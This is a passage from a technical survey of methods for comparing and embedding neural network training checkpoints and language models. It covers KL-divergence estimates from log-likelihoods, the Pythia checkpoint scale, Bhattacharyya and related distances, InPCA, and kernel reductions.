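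Texts that neither model is likely to produce can cause a much larger error. Suppose both models divide nearly all their probability equally between two kinds of text, while a third kind has a probability of $10^{-6}$ under one model and $10^{-12}$ under the other. The divergence between the models is about 0.00001 nats, but if a tenth of the evaluation texts are of the third kind, half the variance is 8.6 nats. A few damaged or very unusual passages can therefore dominate the distance.

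Long texts create another difficulty. In the model map, the ten nearest neighbours of Llama-3-8B have estimated divergences of up to 222 nats per text, and the nearest neighbour of codegemma-2b is 1,655 nats away. The approximation can still hold for differences this large if they are sums of many small, unrelated differences between tokens, because the divergence and the variance then both grow in proportion to length. But a model that is better at code is likely to be better at most tokens in a piece of code, so its differences across those tokens would be related.

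Suppose one model is better by 0.1 nats per token on code and the other by the same amount on prose, and the evaluation set has equal numbers of code and prose texts, each 250 tokens long. If the better model matches the true distribution in each case, the divergence is about 25 nats per text. The difference $d$ averages 25 on code and −25 on prose, which contributes 625 to the variance. Variation between tokens adds about 50, so half the variance is about 338 nats, more than 13 times the divergence.

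With the per-token values, the analyst can centre them within each text, which removes this contrast between code and prose. In the example, the remaining variation gives an estimate of about 25 nats. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues also derive this token-level version, but treat it as the rougher of the two because its proof needs more assumptions. The estimate also tends to be too large, because one model's average advantage varies from token to token within a text. But for checkpoints that share a tokeniser, it avoids an error that can grow with the square of text length.

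They tested the token-level version against full output distributions, using Llama-2-7b and its chat version. At every position, they computed the exact KL divergence between the two models from all the softmax probabilities, then summed these values over each text. Across texts, this sum had a correlation of 0.893 with the squared distance between the models' centred lists of observed-token log-probabilities. The observed tokens alone therefore gave a good indication of which texts these two related models differed on most.

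For the text-level version, they compared all pairs among 287 models that share the Llama-2 tokeniser, after excluding the five with the largest token-level vectors. Exact divergences between whole texts are too hard to compute, so they used the token-level estimate instead and found a correlation of 0.904. This suggests that the distances are in roughly the right order, but the correlation would be just as high if every distance were ten times too large, so the absolute values remain uncertain.

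### A map of 1,018 models

The 2025 map used 10,000 text chunks from the Pile, with five categories of copyrighted material removed. The chunks are up to 1,024 bytes long, average 972 bytes, and cover 17 categories, including web pages, medical papers and code. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues clipped the lowest 2% of the log-likelihoods to limit the influence of extremely improbable texts, then centred the values over texts and then over models. Centring over both removes any constant error specific to one model or one text, but not errors that affect only certain models on certain texts.

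PCA of the centred table needed 42 components to reach 90% of the variance and 82 to reach 95%, far fewer than 1,018 but far more than the two or three usually plotted. A regression on the centred vectors predicted the models' average score on six benchmarks with a correlation of 0.976. The researchers caution that closely related models may have appeared in both the training and test groups, which would make prediction easier. The regression also predicted each model's mean log-likelihood with a correlation of 0.994, even though centring had removed that mean. The pattern of relative strengths across texts is evidently a strong predictor of overall performance.

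The choice of texts affects the map. Models trained on the Pile tended to have higher mean log-likelihoods than their benchmark scores would suggest, probably because they had seen some of the texts in training. The distances between models are less affected, since the derivation allows the texts to come from any distribution close to the models. Adding more code to the texts would move the code models farther apart.

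Clipping needs more care when the rows are checkpoints. Nearly every text is improbable at the start of training, so the lowest values come mostly from the first few rows. With 150 checkpoints, the bottom 2% of the table contains as many values as three full rows, and clipping them could erase much of the variation between the earliest checkpoints. Limiting each text's contribution or removing damaged texts would avoid this.

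### A scale for training runs

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, used the same 10,000 texts and the same centring to measure checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000. They analysed five sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion weights, and seven random seeds of the smallest. They excluded two other seeds whose training loss had spikes, which they had noticed through the divergences, and removed texts whose log-likelihood varied irregularly between checkpoints.

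They divide each estimate by the average text length and report it in bits per byte:

| Models compared | Median divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, last 50,000 steps | 0.011 |
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, first 50,000 steps | 0.067 |
| Final Pythia-410M checkpoints with different seeds | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantisation | 0.44 |
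| Final Pythia checkpoints of different sizes | 0.48 |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 |

Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, had an effect 40 times the typical change between neighbouring late checkpoints. It moved models of the same type in almost the same direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.98. An analyst should therefore evaluate all checkpoints at the same numerical precision, because a change of format could otherwise produce a separate component.

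The larger values are hard to accept as literal code lengths. Kishino and colleagues estimate that the texts contain about 0.71 bits of information per byte, yet the estimated divergence between the smallest and largest Pythia models is 1.7 bits per byte. Encoding one model's text with the other would then require more than twice as many extra bits as the text contains. Differences that persist through a whole text, as in the example of code and prose, may have inflated the estimate. The scale is more convincing for ranking similar comparisons. Other random samples of 10,000 Pile texts gave consistent values, but the researchers didn't test texts from other domains.

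How the Pythia paths look also depends on the plotting method. When Kishino and colleagues plotted them with PCA, the different model sizes overlapped, whereas t-SNE separated them. PCA keeps the largest shared variation, which in a training run is mostly the general improvement across all sizes. t-SNE is designed to keep each point near its closest neighbours and doesn't preserve long distances, so it can separate sizes that differ in less dominant directions. Models that overlap in the PCA plot can still make different predictions. At the final checkpoint, the 410-million-weight model had an estimated divergence of 0.28 from the next size up, compared with about 0.11 between runs of the same size with different seeds. The gaps and jumps in a t-SNE plot aren't reliable measures of distance either, and some of the jumps became less marked in three dimensions.

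Late in training, the outputs changed much less than the weights. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance travelled by the weights grew roughly in proportion to time, while the squared distance between log-likelihood vectors grew roughly as time to the power 0.2. Ten times as many steps multiplied the squared distance by about 10 for the weights and about 1.6 for the log-likelihood vectors. Kishino and colleagues suggest that many different weights give nearly the same outputs. Random fluctuation between checkpoints could also lower the exponent, because it adds the same amount to the squared distance however far apart the checkpoints are.

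### Fixed responses to prompts

Chat models answer prompts, so the probability of a free-standing text may not be the most relevant quantity. The 552-model map by Oyama and colleagues therefore uses pairs of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ from Tulu3 and Infinity-Instruct, two collections of training examples for assistants. Each entry in a model's vector is $\log p(y\mid x)$, the sum of the log-probabilities of the response tokens only. They clip the lowest 2% of values, as in the 2025 map. Half the mean squared difference between two models' centred vectors then approximates the KL divergence between their response distributions, averaged over prompts.

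The responses are fixed in advance, which makes the models comparable, but the result depends on the responses' particular wording. After preference training, a version of Tulu-3-8B gave the Tulu3 responses a mean log-likelihood of −149.7, down from −125.7. The model may have shifted probability to different answers, so the fall doesn't show that its own answers had become worse.

To separate use of the prompt from general familiarity with the response, Oyama and colleagues subtract the log-likelihood of the response without its prompt:

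$$\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y).$$

This difference is a form of pointwise mutual information. For the same two models, its mean rose slightly, from 97.3 to 99.6, so the prompt helped predict the responses about as much as before, even though they had become less probable. The contrast between data sets was clearer for SmolLM2-1.7B. After training on Tulu3, the mean log-likelihood rose by 108.4 on Tulu3 responses and fell by 34.5 on Infinity-Instruct responses. Evaluating on only one of these data sets would have made the change look like a general improvement or a general decline.

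The researchers also kept the responses fixed and changed the prompts by repeating them, adding "Let's think step by step", or doing both. The shift from doing both was approximately the sum of the two separate shifts. The same design would work on training checkpoints, where a table of these shifts would show when a network became sensitive to an instruction, separately from its growing familiarity with the responses.

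### Storage, shortened lists and sampled tokens

A language model must compute its whole output distribution to get the loss, so recording more of the distribution mainly requires extra storage. Olsson and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. At two bytes per number, the losses at 10,000 positions take 20 kilobytes per checkpoint, while the full distributions take 1.3 gigabytes. For 200 checkpoints, the totals are 4 megabytes and 262 gigabytes.

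A log-likelihood vector for 10,000 texts is only 20 kilobytes, but the model has to read every text in full to compute it. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues did this in about 10 minutes on one graphics card for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, 200 checkpoints would take about 33 hours. The same pass produces millions of per-token losses, which would still fit in a few megabytes per checkpoint.

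Storing the 50 most probable tokens at each position, with their probabilities, takes about 2 megabytes per checkpoint. This record shows which alternatives the model found probable, including the "Dursley" that it predicted instead of "Potter". For PCA, however, each column must refer to the same token at every checkpoint, and the 50 most probable tokens change during training. One can choose a fixed list using probabilities averaged over the run, always include the observed token, and add one column for the total probability of all other tokens.

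The combined column can hide changes. If the list keeps only the first class, the predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both become 0.5 for that class and 0.5 for everything else. Merging classes can never increase a KL divergence, so a shortened list gives a lower bound on the true divergence. The bound is usually close if the combined column holds little probability at every checkpoint, though very large log-ratios among rare tokens can still make it loose. Early in training, when predictions are spread over the whole vocabulary, the combined column may hold most of the probability.

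The analyst can also save space by sampling tokens. Keeping the contexts fixed, they draw a few tokens at each position from the average prediction over all checkpoints, then record the log-probability of those tokens at every checkpoint. For the two predictions above, the average is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), so each draw has a 50% chance of being the second or third class and revealing the difference. Five independent draws would miss it only about 3% of the time. Unlike the observed text, these samples include wrong answers to which some checkpoint gives high probability.

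With samples, we also don't need to assume that the models are close. If the tokens come from model $p$, the average of $\log p-\log q$ over them is an unbiased estimate of $\mathrm{KL}(p,q)$ at those contexts. However, each model needs its own samples, which every other model must then evaluate. For 200 checkpoints, that means 39,800 ordered pairs, whereas a shared set of observed tokens needs only one list of losses per checkpoint.

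An evaluation can also have the model generate whole texts, so that the contexts come from the model too. This suits questions about how a model behaves when it writes freely, such as whether it starts repeating itself. But checkpoints that generate different texts no longer share an evaluation set, so trajectory PCA would require evaluating every checkpoint on one common collection of the generated texts.

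### Matching the record to the question

| Record | Questions it can answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token losses | When did the network learn to predict particular tokens, and did several kinds of token improve together? | Which alternatives gained or lost probability |
| Log-likelihood of each text | Which models resemble each other across domains, even with different tokenisers? | Where in a text they differ, and changes that cancel within it |
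| Log-likelihood of responses, with and without prompts | When did the network begin to use a prompt or instruction? | The responses it would have written itself |
| Most probable tokens | Which errors or alternatives replaced one another? | Changes among the tokens outside the list |
| Full distributions | How did all the probabilities change at a given position? | Behaviour in contexts outside the evaluation set |

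For a single training run, it is reasonable to save per-token losses on a large evaluation set at every checkpoint and full distributions on a small part of it. With 2,000 positions and 200 checkpoints, the full distributions take about 52 gigabytes. The analyst can then run PCA on the full log-probabilities and on the losses at the same positions. For a fair comparison, the analyst has to weight each token's log-probability by approximately how often that token follows its context, using the final model's probabilities, for example. If the score curves agree, the losses on the larger set are probably adequate for following the path of training. If a component appears only in the full log-probabilities, its largest loadings show which unobserved tokens changed in probability.

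## Which distance between predicted distributions should an embedding keep?

An analyst who has saved full output distributions still has to choose how to measure the distance between two predictions. In the last step of the toy run, the correct-class logit rises from 3 to 6 on input A and from 0 to 2 on input B. A moves further by Euclidean distance between class-centred logits (2.45 against B's 1.63), but B moves further by Bhattacharyya distance, a common measure of the difference between probability distributions (0.118 against A's 0.028). A's prediction was already confident, so its probabilities changed much less than B's.

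### Six distances for one training step

Let $p$ and $q$ be two predictions for the same input. Several distances depend only on their overlap,

$$\beta=\sum_c\sqrt{p_c\,q_c},$$

which is 1 for identical predictions and 0 for predictions with no possible class in common. The Bhattacharyya distance is $-\log\beta$. The Hellinger distance is the Euclidean distance between the square roots of the probabilities, $\sqrt{2(1-\beta)}$. Since the squares of those square roots sum to one, every prediction is a point on a sphere. The Fisher–Rao distance, $2\arccos\beta$, is the length of the shortest path along that sphere if its radius is 2.

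The symmetrised KL divergence is $\mathrm{KL}(p,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q,p)$. The remaining two are Euclidean distances, one between the probabilities and one between their centred log-ratios, which equal the class-centred logits.

Bhattacharyya distance and symmetrised KL behave like squared distances, so the table shows the other four squared. Two rows are also multiplied by constants so that the four middle rows agree for very small changes. The last column shows a two-class prediction changing from 99% for one class to 99% for the other.

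| Squared distance | A's last step | B's last step | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, probabilities | 0.011 | 0.309 | 1.92 |
| Hellinger, times 4 | 0.221 | 0.888 | 6.41 |
| Fisher–Rao | 0.222 | 0.905 | 7.51 |
| Bhattacharyya, times 8 | 0.224 | 0.941 | 12.9 |
| Symmetrised KL | 0.257 | 0.907 | 9.01 |
| Euclidean, centred log-ratios | 6.00 | 2.67 | 42.2 |

For a small change $dp$ in the prediction, each of the middle four equals $\sum_c dp_c^2/p_c$. This is the Fisher information metric, which measures how easily the two predictions can be told apart by drawing labels from them. In logits, it is $dz^\top M\,dz$, where $M=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ is the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits. The four distances are therefore nearly equal for neighbouring checkpoints, though they can differ a lot for distant ones.

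### Confident predictions and tiny probabilities

If training continues until A's correct-class logit reaches 12, the probability of that class rises from 0.995 to 0.99999. On the table's scale, the squared distance for this step is large only for centred log-ratios, at 24. It is 0.030 for symmetrised KL, 0.018 for Bhattacharyya and 0.00004 for probabilities.

Centred log-ratios also magnify changes in very small probabilities. If one of three classes falls from a probability of $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$ because its logit drops, the squared distance is 57 for centred log-ratios, 0.0009 for symmetrised KL and 0.0004 for Bhattacharyya. Centred log-ratios are therefore useful for studying how far a network keeps separating its classes after it has learned them, but a poor choice for finding which predictions visibly changed.

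The Bhattacharyya distance from a prediction to the certain, correct answer is $-\tfrac12\log p_y$, half the cross-entropy loss, which is finite unless the correct class has probability zero. Under symmetrised KL, the certain answer is infinitely far from every uncertain prediction, so the last part of training looks longer. But Bhattacharyya distance grows faster between predictions that are confident in opposite directions, as the reversal column shows. The distances between probabilities, between their square roots, and on the sphere are all bounded, so they barely distinguish a confident mistake from an extremely confident one.

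### From distances to coordinates

*Visualizing probabilistic models* (Quinn, Clement and colleagues, 2018) introduced intensive principal component analysis (InPCA), which turns these distances into coordinates. For a training run, each entry of the matrix $D$ is the Bhattacharyya distance between two checkpoints, averaged over inputs. Double centring gives $W=-\tfrac12JDJ$, which would be the usual $FF^\top$ if the distances were squared Euclidean ones. The eigendecomposition $W=U\Lambda U^\top$ then gives checkpoint $i$ the coordinate $U_{ik}\sqrt{|\Lambda_k|}$ on component $k$, with components ordered by decreasing $|\Lambda_k|$.

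Ignoring the sign matters because some eigenvalues can be negative. For input A alone, the three checkpoints give

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.228&0.457\\0.228&0&0.028\\0.457&0.028&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}0.149&-0.036&-0.113\\-0.036&0.006&0.030\\-0.113&0.030&0.082\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $W$ are 0.243, −0.005 and 0. One is negative because no ordinary triangle has these distances. The sides would be their square roots, 0.477, 0.167 and 0.676, and the longest exceeds the sum of the other two. The first coordinates of the checkpoints are 0.386, −0.096 and −0.290, and the second are 0.016, −0.057 and 0.041. To recover a distance, we take the squared difference in the first coordinate and subtract the squared difference in the second. Between checkpoints 2 and 3 this gives $0.194^2-0.097^2=0.028$, which matches the original distance.

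A coordinate with a negative eigenvalue is called imaginary, because its square counts as negative, or time-like, by analogy with time in special relativity. Two points can look far apart in a plot that includes such a coordinate even when the distance between them is zero.

Whether negative eigenvalues appear depends on the evaluation set. If we average the distances over A and B, the three checkpoints form an ordinary triangle, and the eigenvalues are 0.145, 0.013 and 0.

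InPCA places checkpoints but has no loadings, so it doesn't directly show which inputs a component concerns. Each input's contribution can still be calculated, because $D$ is an average over inputs and so $W$ is too. If $W_n$ is the centred matrix for input $n$ alone, that input contributes $u^\top W_nu/N$ to the eigenvalue for eigenvector $u$. In the toy run, A contributes 82% of the first InPCA component and about 90% of the first logit component.

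Rows can also be test images instead of checkpoints. Quinn and colleagues applied InPCA to a classifier of handwritten digits, with each point representing one of 10,000 test images at a single stage of training. The images formed one cloud at first and ten clusters by the end of training.

### Why some distances saturate as inputs are added

One way to combine a distance over many inputs is to treat the labels of all $N$ inputs as a single joint outcome. If the predictions for different inputs are independent, the joint overlap is the product of the individual overlaps. If every input changes as B did, with $\beta=0.889$, the squared Hellinger distance on the joint outcome is $2(1-0.889^N)$, which is 0.22 for one input, 1.38 for ten and 2.00 for a hundred. If every input changes as A did, the distance is 0.06, 0.49 and 1.88, and it also reaches 2.00 with a thousand inputs. With enough inputs,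 nearly all pairs of checkpoints therefore look equally far apart.

The logarithm in the Bhattacharyya distance turns the product into a sum, so dividing by $N$ gives the average over inputs. This average stays at 0.118 in the first case and 0.028 in the second, regardless of the number of inputs. Hellinger distance doesn't saturate either if it is averaged over inputs from the start. Ordinary PCA on a table of $\sqrt{p_c}$ uses this average of squared Hellinger distances. It provides loadings, has no negative eigenvalues, and follows the Fisher metric for small changes, so it is a sensible first choice when predictions on individual inputs don't change almost completely during training.

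Quinn and colleagues arrived at the Bhattacharyya distance by another route. They considered $N$ independent copies of the same system and divided the squared Hellinger distance, in the table's scaling, by the number of copies:

$$\frac{8(1-\beta^N)}{N}\;\longrightarrow\;-8\log\beta\quad\text{as }N\to0 .$$

For B's last step, this is 0.08 at $N=100$, 0.55 at $N=10$, 0.89 at $N=1$ and 0.94 in the limit. Physicists often use the same trick for disordered magnets, although a fraction of a copy has no physical meaning. Quinn and colleagues tested the method on the Ising model, a grid of small magnets that each point up or down. The predictions wrapped around the sphere much more on a 4 by 4 grid than on a 2 by 2 grid, and four copies of the smaller grid had a similar effect. The zero-copy limit recovered the two-dimensional sheet that the model's two parameters trace out.

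In *Visualizing probabilistic models in Minkowski space with intensive symmetrized Kullback-Leibler embedding*, Teoh, Quinn and colleagues (2019) explain why a Euclidean embedding works poorly for such data. If it keeps the Fisher metric, no two points can be further apart than $\pi$, the largest Fisher–Rao distance. A long path through many clearly different predictions must therefore curl up, and in the Hellinger embedding, $M$ predictions with almost no overlap need about $M-1$ dimensions. Allowing negative squared distances removes the limit on distance.

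### How the distance changes the number of dimensions

Symmetrised KL has a simple form for softmax outputs. If $\Delta z_c$ and $\Delta p_c$ are the changes in logit and probability, then

$$D_{\mathrm{sKL}}=\sum_c\Delta z_c\,\Delta p_c .$$

Adding the same offset to every logit does not affect the distance, because the probability changes sum to zero. The distance is large only when logits and probabilities both change, which puts it between the first and last rows of the table. On B's last step it is $2\times0.454=0.907$.

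Any product can be written as a difference of two squares,

$$\Delta z\,\Delta p=\tfrac14(\Delta z+\Delta p)^2-\tfrac14(\Delta z-\Delta p)^2 ,$$

so each logit contributes one real and one imaginary coordinate. Teoh and colleagues use this to prove that a model with $N$ natural parameters (for a classifier, the logits relative to one reference class) needs at most $N$ real and $N$ imaginary dimensions. The proof covers exponential families, a broad class that includes coin tosses and dice. For biased coins sampled evenly along the Fisher–Rao distance, their formula gives two eigenvalues, 1.06 and −0.06. The negative one would vanish if the probability were a linear function of the logit, so it comes from the curve in softmax.

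They then embedded the same coins with other divergences from the same family. Symmetrised KL gave only two nonzero eigenvalues, while with Bhattacharyya distance the eigenvalues kept shrinking over several orders of magnitude, so the number of small components depends partly on the choice of distance. Symmetrised KL's limit on the number of dimensions is of little practical help for a large evaluation set, since it allows up to 900,000 dimensions for 50,000 images with ten classes. The choice of distance also sometimes hardly matters, as the embeddings looked virtually identical for Cauchy distributions, a family with very heavy tails.

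### One manifold for thousands of networks

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) made the largest use of InPCA on training runs in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained networks of six architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. The architectures were a fully connected network, a plain convolutional network (AllCNN), a small and a large residual network, a ConvMixer and a vision transformer. The networks had from 0.3 million to 43.9 million weights.

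The runs also differed in optimiser (gradient descent with or without Nesterov's acceleration, or Adam), batch size, weight decay, data augmentation and random seed. Of 3,120 configurations, 824 were excluded because they failed numerically or never learned, leaving 2,296. The exclusions removed more vision transformers and large residual networks than other types. Each remaining run had about 70 checkpoints, saved more often early in training, which gave 151,407 models in total. A smaller experiment on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, gave 792 models from two residual networks and a vision transformer.

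| Evaluation images | Stress explained by 3 dimensions | By 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, 50,000 training images | 84% | 96% |

Explained stress measures how well the first $d$ components reproduce $W$:

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k>d}\Lambda_k^2}{\sum_k\Lambda_k^2}} .$$

The share of stress a component explains can be lower or higher than the share of variance it explains. For eigenvalues of 3 and 1, the first component explains 75% of the variance and 68% of the stress. For one eigenvalue of 10 and a hundred of 0.1, it explains 50% of the variance and 90% of the stress, because squaring makes the many small eigenvalues almost negligible.

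The two landmarks in this work are "ignorance", a prediction that gives every class the same probability, and "truth", which gives the correct class a probability of 1 on every image. On the CIFAR-10 training images, the first component roughly followed the distance to truth, which is half the loss. The second component was imaginary, which makes the plots hard to read by eye. Some well-trained models were more than 4 units from truth in the plot, although their Bhattacharyya distance from it was below 0.2.

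For this reason Mao and colleagues also used the full distances to compare whole runs. Because runs learn at different speeds, the researchers compared them at equal progress, defined as the position of the nearest point on the geodesic, the shortest Fisher–Rao path from ignorance to truth. Architecture separated the runs most clearly, followed by the optimiser and batch size. Large and small residual networks followed similar paths, but the large ones got further in the same number of updates.

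### Four points that rebuild the embedding

Mao and colleagues then asked how little information they needed to reproduce the picture. They ran InPCA on only four points, which define at most three dimensions: ignorance, truth and two averages of models, one near 20% progress and one near 80%. After leaving out models whose distance from truth was above 2, they used the distances to place the other models in the resulting coordinates.

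After rotation, the result resembled the original embedding, with a root mean square difference of 0.06. It also preserved pairwise distances about as well as the first eight dimensions of the original InPCA. A suggested explanation is that different networks learn the same easy images first and the same hard ones last, so two intermediate points are enough to describe the bend in the path. However, the two averages come from the same runs that the embedding describes, and the excluded models fit worst. The reconstruction summarises what typical runs have in common. A stronger test would place new architectures in coordinates built without them.

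### Does the shared manifold depend on the distance?

Mao and colleagues tried symmetrised KL on a subset of the models. In smaller experiments, the first three dimensions explained slightly more stress than with Bhattacharyya distance. The runs also spread out near the end, where symmetrised KL stretches distances as predictions approach the true labels. The two distances had to agree on small steps because they share the Fisher metric.

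PCA of the raw probabilities is a more independent check. Three components explained 91% of the variance on training images and 86% on test images, so the data again looked low-dimensional. But runs of different architectures, which lay close together under InPCA, now differed markedly, and the geodesic was no longer far from all of them. A cloud of unusual models was also no longer visible. These models were further from truth than ignorance was, so they must have been confidently wrong on some images, and distances between raw probabilities have an upper limit for such mistakes.

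In reply, Mao and colleagues say that PCA distorts the manifold because it doesn't respect the natural metric on probability distributions, and that InPCA's results match their analysis of the full distances. That is a good reason to prefer the Fisher metric for measuring how distinguishable the predictions are, but it doesn't settle whether architectures follow "the same" path under other metrics. On this evidence, the low dimension holds up better under a change of distance than the closeness of the architectures does. None of their checks uses centred logits, under which confident runs would keep moving and would have no common end point at truth.

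### Does it depend on the images?

To test how the number of images affects the embedding, Mao and colleagues recomputed it with random subsets of 5,000, 500 and 50 training images and placed the original models in the new coordinates. Even with 500 images, 1% of the set, the result looked similar. They also used subsets of 1,000, 100 and 10 test images. In the main text, they call the preserved distances consistently high, but in the appendix they describe low values and more diffuse manifolds on test data.

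Replacing training images with test images made a bigger difference. The architectures became more distinct, and fully connected networks and vision transformers split into separate branches according to data augmentation. The runs also no longer ended at the same point. With poorly trained models excluded, final distances from truth reached 0.58 on test images, compared with 0.02 on training images.

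Mao and colleagues also report a stricter measure than stress, which is one minus the ratio of the total error in the pairwise distances to the total distance. Ten dimensions reached 56% on test images, or 52% if the coordinates came from training images. Differences between models on training images thus carried over fairly well to test images, but nearly half of the test distance lay outside the first ten dimensions. All these images came from the same ten categories, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the runs would stay together on drawings, damaged photographs or unfamiliar objects.

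### Does it depend on shared starts and ends?

On training images, almost every run starts near ignorance (uniform predictions) and ends near truth (the correct labels). With ten classes, the Bhattacharyya distance between these two points is $\tfrac12\log 10 \approx 1.15$, and much of the variation between models therefore reflects how far training has gone.

Suppose 100 runs travel from 0 to 1 along a common axis. Each also curves away from the axis in a half sine wave of height 0.3, in a direction unique to that run. The runs share only their start, their end and the axis between them. That axis accounts for only 65% of the variance but explains 95% of the stress, because the remaining variance is spread over 100 directions. High explained stress is therefore weak evidence that runs follow the same path.

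Closeness at equal progress isn't enough either. The average squared distance between two of these constructed runs is 0.09, on a scale where the distance from start to end is 1. Mao and colleagues report an average distance of about 0.1 within the cluster of fully connected networks and vision transformers, which is also about 9% of the distance from start to end.

The geodesic provides better evidence. In the constructed example, the straight axis is closer to each run than the runs are to one another. In the real data, the geodesic was far from all the runs, even though it shares their start and end, so the runs must have bent away from it in similar directions. Every image approaches its correct label at the same rate along the geodesic, so a shared bend fits the idea that networks learn images in a similar order.

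Mao and colleagues also tested different starting points by training AllCNN networks to fit random labels, using three sets of them, before training on the true labels. Three dimensions still explained more than 87% of the stress. The runs passed near ignorance, and by about 27% progress most were within 0.15 of networks trained normally. On test images they spread more and finished with higher error. So a common start isn't strictly necessary, though the experiment used only one architecture and one optimiser.

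Mao and colleagues used synthetic data so that they could vary both the starting points and the inputs. The inputs were 200-dimensional Gaussian vectors in five classes, with variances that were either nearly equal in all directions or fell off quickly. Ten dimensions explained 87% of the stress according to the main text, or 99% according to the appendix, when training began near ignorance. They explained 85% when training began from ten widely separated regions, and the first few dimensions explained less than they did with fewer regions. Mao and colleagues conclude that low dimensionality comes from both the structure of the data and the usual practice of starting near ignorance.

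### What linear models explain

Mao and colleagues (2025) worked out how these sources act in linear regression. They applied PCA to the residuals (predictions minus targets), using Euclidean distance. For regression, this is consistent with the earlier distances. Quinn and colleagues show that if each prediction has Gaussian noise of fixed size, the Bhattacharyya distance is proportional to the squared Euclidean distance between predictions. The two distances differ for classifiers, so Mao and colleagues' theory doesn't cover the effects of softmax described above.

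The covariance of the residuals, given in the first section, has one part that depends on the targets and another that depends on the starting weights. To study both parts, Mao and colleagues assume that the kernel eigenvalues fall as $\lambda_i=e^{-c(i-1)}$. A large $c$ means that a few directions hold most of the variation in the data. Their analysis also uses the number of steps $T$ and the ratio $\sigma_*/\sigma_w$ of the size of the true weights to that of the random starting weights.

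The target part is low-dimensional for almost any data. If all the kernel eigenvalues were equal, every error would shrink at the same rate and the path would be a straight line. Unequal eigenvalues bend the path, but only into a few dimensions. Under Mao and colleagues' bound, the eleventh eigenvalue of the target part is at most 1.6% of the first if the largest kernel eigenvalue is 1,000 times the smallest, and at most 0.005% if the ratio is 10. A steeper data spectrum therefore adds dimensions to this part, which they admit seems counter-intuitive.

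A steep spectrum helps with the part due to starting weights, whose eigenvalues are proportional to

$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha\lambda_i)^{2T}}{2-\alpha\lambda_i},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Take $c=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.5$. After 50 steps, the twenty-first eigenvalue is 0.17% of the first, but after 100,000 steps it is 74%. The random starting weights barely affect the outputs along a direction with a small kernel eigenvalue, but that small effect takes a long time to disappear. PCA with a row for every step counts all that time, so longer training makes this part look higher-dimensional. Saving checkpoints more densely early in training, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, reduces the effect.

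In the numerical calculations, fewer than three dimensions held 95% of the variance throughout a connected region of settings with small starting weights ($\sigma_*/\sigma_w$ above about 9). With larger starting weights and a nearly flat data spectrum, the runs needed many more dimensions at every training length. Mao and colleagues place most of the CIFAR-10 experiments in the first regime. They also say the earlier experiments with distant starting points were not low-dimensional, whereas the 2023 paper calls them effectively low-dimensional and gives figures of 87% and 85%. The two descriptions may reflect different thresholds, but the later paper doesn't explain the difference.

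Mao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, using either raw pixels or features from a fixed image transform. These models couldn't fit the training data perfectly, but they traced out a manifold similar to that of the deep networks. Two InPCA dimensions explained about 71% of the stress for all the models together. Coordinates computed only from the linear models explained nearly as much, though they fitted the deep networks less well when tested on those networks alone. Much of the shared shape can therefore arise from the images, the labels and nearly uniform initial predictions, without hidden layers that learn features.

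## How can a kernel with many outputs be reduced to one matrix?

For each pair of inputs, the eNTK of a network with $C$ outputs gives a $C\times C$ block, $K(x,x')$. An analyst must combine these blocks into one ordinary matrix before computing eigenvectors. Storage is also a problem, because the blocks for $N$ inputs hold $N^2C^2$ entries. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland, 2022) estimates that the full kernel for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and ten classes takes more than 1.8 terabytes. A kernel with one number for each pair of images takes about 18 gigabytes.

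### The available reductions

Several reductions choose a direction $a$ in class space, which is a list of $C$ numbers with unit length, and compute the ordinary kernel of the single output $a^\top f$:

$$k_a(x,x')=a^\top K(x,x')\,a .$$

If $a$ has a 1 for class $c$ and zeros elsewhere, the result is the kernel of class $c$. If every entry is $1/\sqrt C$, the result is the sum-of-logits kernel, which Mohamadi and colleagues call the pseudo-NTK. A random $a$ gives the kernel of a random projection of the outputs.

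| Reduction | Value for inputs $x$ and $x'$ | Gradients per input | Eigenvector has one entry for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class | $K_{cc}$ | 1 | Input |
| Sum of logits | $\frac1C\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}$ | 1 | Input |
| Random projection | $a^\top Ka$ | 1 per draw | Input |
| Trace over classes | $\sum_c K_{cc}$ | $C$ | Input |
| Flattened | The whole block $K$ | $C$ | Input-class pair |

Flattening arranges the blocks in one $NC\times NC$ matrix and keeps every entry. The other reductions give an $N\times N$ matrix. For a network with $W$ weights, computing the inner products takes about $N^2W$ operations for a single direction, $N^2CW$ for the trace and $N^2C^2W$ for the flattened kernel.

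A layerwise kernel includes only the gradients for one layer's weights. It still has a $C\times C$ block for each pair of inputs, so the analyst has to choose one of the reductions in the table.

Computing the trace takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, but random projections can estimate it. If the entries of $a$ are independent standard normal variables, the expected value of $a^\top Ka$ is the trace. Averaging over several draws of $a$ reduces the error by a factor of the square root of the number of draws.

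### When every reduction agrees

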